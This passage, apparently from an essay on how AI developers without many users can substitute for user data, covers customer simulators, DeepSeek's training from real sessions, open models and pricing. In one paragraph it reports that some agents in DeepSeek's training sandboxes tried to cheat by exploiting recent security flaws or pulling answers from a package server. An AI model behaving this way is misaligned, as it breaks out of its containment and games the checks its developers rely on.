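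The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The researchers also scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, results and ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Simulated customers tended to make the agent's job too easy. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o playing a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person would ask for help with a return. An agent trained only on simulated customers like this would get little practice at asking for missing details.

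GPT-5.1 also rated the agent in the same conversations as much more human-like than the people who had talked to it did. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users scored no higher than the best general-purpose models, and a prompt based on the study's findings made one simulator less realistic overall.

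*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a study involving people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were and hard tasks look harder. They matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so a developer that relied on them might not notice that its product served these groups badly.

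Both studies used simulators to test agents, so they provide only indirect evidence about training. The people who played customers were also following instructions, and real customers with money at stake may be harder to imitate. But the results cast doubt on some of the scores above. DeepSeek had its own model play the customer in τ²-Bench, so its score of 80.3% may overstate how well the agent would do with people.

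An entrant can at least measure how wrong its simulator is. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking the conclusions with people on a smaller set of tasks. Their own check took about 500 conversations, which a start-up could easily afford. Collecting enough human conversations to train a better simulator would cost more, and nobody has yet shown how many are needed.

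### Why DeepSeek went back to real sessions

Nine months after V3.2, DeepSeek had started to build training tasks from real work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how the company encouraged employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their daily jobs and, if they wished, to send back records and complaints. DeepSeek built imitations of the business software that appeared in those records, recreated the conditions in which the model had failed, and trained the model on the resulting tasks by reinforcement learning.

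For programming, DeepSeek combined such sessions with public code from GitHub. It kept the sessions with very complex tasks or poor results. One AI agent chose a starting point in the code and decided what to test, and another set up the software. Several more attempted the resulting task, and an inspector agent checked it for errors and ways to cheat. If the inspector found a problem, a repair agent fixed the task and sent it back for another check.

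DeepSeek used no new algorithms in post-training and credits better synthetic data and environments with "essentially all" of the resulting improvement. It does not separate the contribution of the real sessions from that of the GitHub tasks, but it evidently thought real sessions were worth collecting even though it already had an effective method for making artificial tasks. The number of people involved was presumably tiny compared with ChatGPT's audience, and an entrant could make a similar arrangement with its own staff and a few friendly businesses.

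The method also needs a lot of ordinary computing in addition to AI chips. DeepSeek ran millions of sandboxes (isolated copies of a computer system) at once and could fit more than 2,500 on one machine, so each million required up to 400 machines. Some agents tried to cheat by exploiting recently published security flaws or retrieving answers from a server that supplied software packages. An entrant would need engineers who could contain such behaviour.

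### Open models and first customers

An entrant can skip pretraining by starting from an open model, as Cursor and Cognition did with Moonshot's. The American start-up Prime Intellect did the same with a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Prime Intellect's version scored 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and beat Z.ai's post-trained version by 8%. Prime Intellect also released the environments it had used, so other newcomers could start with both the base model and the training tasks.

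However, the largest open models are expensive to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip has. Under a cap, entrants would also depend on other developers continuing to publish their models, or on models already public when the cap began.

An entrant with a working model can try to win users on price. Moonshot launched Kimi K2 with a free web version and charged developers $0.60 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. An agent that read a million tokens and wrote 50,000 would have cost about 73 cents. Pricing like this is the kind of subsidy that lets an entrant catch up in Hagiu and Wright's model, if it attracts people whose data the firm may use.

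Publishing the model can undermine that plan, because anyone can run an open model on their own servers, where its developer sees none of the conversations. When Cursor built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, the records of programmers' work went to Cursor. Releasing the model openly increased its use, but much of the resulting data could go to Moonshot's competitors.

A narrow product may be a better way to collect data. An entrant that makes an agent only for insurance claims needs to learn about only a few programs and kinds of request. As with NVIDIA's assistant, a few dozen corrected mistakes may be enough to improve the agent. Expanding later is difficult because the entrant's insurance records help little with other work.

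### Which kinds of task still favour incumbents

Developers without users can best replace user data on tasks where a program can check the answer. They can take mathematics problems and software bugs from public sources, generate more, and train on them without collecting human judgments. Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading models on Artificial Analysis's old index, though later models from Moonshot and DeepSeek were well behind on the harder one. These gaps can't be attributed to user data, because DeepSeek's model is small, using at most 16 billion parameters per token, and the leading companies also have more compute.

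Automatic checks don't always measure success correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check, a database comparison, had marked as failures. They also judged a third of the conversations marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from known faults in the benchmark. Still, customer service is harder to check automatically than it looks, and an incumbent can learn from its users what a database comparison misses.

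Entrants can make surprising progress with rubrics and AI judges on tasks where quality is a matter of taste. Moonshot had Kimi K2 compare pairs of its own answers against written principles, and used tasks with known answers to keep the model's judgments accurate. After more than 3,000 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models. Moonshot already had users through its chatbot in China, but the result suggests that a developer can train a model whose writing people like without an audience as large as ChatGPT's.

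Incumbents still have an advantage because they can test their assistants live on millions of ordinary people. An entrant will take longer to notice that users' preferences have changed or that an update has made its assistant annoying.

Substitutes for user data are weakest for jobs that take hours inside a customer's own systems. A vendor can copy Slack's interface for $300,000, but the copy won't contain ten years of a company's messages, half-finished spreadsheets and unwritten rules about who approves what. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected this kind of office work to be one of the main growth areas for training environments, so it is likely to become more important.

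Contracts often bar incumbents from training on their business customers' work, so they need copies, volunteers or partners, just as developers without users do. A large audience helps a developer attract partners, apart from any usage logs it provides. Barber and Denain mention that OpenAI has worked with the shopping platform Shopify and the payments company Stripe, and think it likely that such partners help to build environments or tasks. Shopify has much more reason to help an assistant that can send it millions of shoppers than an unknown one.

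An entrant could instead offer a bank or a hospital a custom agent at cost, in return for permission to train on its work. Each agreement would cover only one organisation's systems, so the entrant would need many agreements to get varied enough data. The discounts could soon cost more than its base model did.
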